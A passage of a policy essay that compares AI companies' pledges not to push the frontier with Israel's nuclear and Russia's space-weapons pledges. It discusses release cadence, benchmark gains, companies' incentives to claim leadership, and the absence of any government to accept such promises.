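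False triggers may still be a smaller problem in AI than in space, because genuine ones come so soon. Suppose that each quarter there is a 25 per cent chance that some company other than the two that pledged really does act. The two pledges then have only about a 27 per cent chance of surviving a year. When they end, the cause is a mistake in about 11 per cent of cases and a third company's action in the rest. Better monitoring would therefore prolong the restraint only slightly.

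### Weeks instead of decades

Israel's pledge has lasted for more than sixty years and Russia's for more than twenty, but an AI pledge that names a fixed level of ability would probably lapse soon after it was made. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The best verified scores on ARC-AGI-3, all without the adapted setup, rose from about half a per cent in March to 7.8 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. Faisal reports that ARC Prize already plans a replacement test for early 2027.

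Israel's pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and Russia's not to be the first to place weapons in space, would each forbid nothing once another country had done so. A promise about relative position can keep applying, because there is a new best AI model every few weeks. A company that promises never to release a model better than the best one available can catch up when a rival moves ahead, but can't go beyond that new level until a rival does.

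If every leading company made and strictly kept this promise, the best released model would never improve, though unreleased models could. Few companies would accept that, so a real promise would probably allow small steps, as the word "meaningfully" did in Dustin Moskovitz's account of what Dario Amodei told him. But if three companies each exceeded the best available model by one index point every six weeks, the leading score would rise by 26 points in a year. Artificial Analysis measured a smaller gap, 23 points, between Argon and Google's previous model of similar size, which was more than seven months older. The three companies could therefore make a whole generation of progress without any of them taking a step that its critics could call large.

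### Several companies, with reasons to boast

Israel was the only state in its region that made the pledge, and for decades it had to watch only a few neighbours, none of them close to a bomb. An AI company has to watch everyone who might produce a leading model. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each led or tied for first on at least one measure, and the makers of Grok, Muse and Kimi were ahead of Google on at least one test. A pledge by any one of these companies would have lapsed almost immediately, regardless of what the others thought of it.

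Having many competitors helps a pledge in one way, because they release their models in public and independent testers publish scores within days, or even on launch day. Nobody could examine Dimona like that. At least for general release, outsiders can establish the date beyond dispute, even if they disagree about how good the model is.

Israel benefited from silence, but an AI company has to tell customers about a model to sell it. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI researcher advertised GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company considers capable of considerably speeding up AI development, as available for $20 a month. Google launched both Argon and Carbon at half price.

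Governments worry that a rival has hidden a weapon, and their typical mistake is to miss one. With AI, the typical mistake would be to believe a false claim, because companies have a commercial reason to say they are first. A competitor could use such a claim as an excuse, and an honest one might be deceived by it. The exception is a model that a company finds more valuable to use than to sell, perhaps because it speeds up the company's own research. That company would gain from silence, much as Israel did, and its rivals would have to guess whether it had such a model.

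### Nobody to accept the promise

Israel made its pledge to the United States, which wanted to hear it and supplied Israel with arms. Nixon's understanding with Meir gave the word "introduce" a working meaning because the US government's opinion was the only one that mattered much to Israel.

No government seems to have accepted an AI company's promise to stay behind its rivals, or to have given anything in return. The closest equivalent is an investor such as Moskovitz, who believed he had received an assurance. An investor can sell shares or complain, but he can't decide for everyone else what "advance the frontier" means, which is partly why the argument over Claude 3 remained unresolved. The states that have joined Russia's space pledge can't reward Russia for keeping it or punish a breach either.

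Government testing might one day give someone enough knowledge to fill the role. TrustList records that Google put Carbon through the American government's voluntary process for testing models before release, so officials may have learned what it could do before most customers did. Such testing informs officials about a model's abilities, but it does not commit them to a view of what the developer has promised or which rival would free the developer from that promise.
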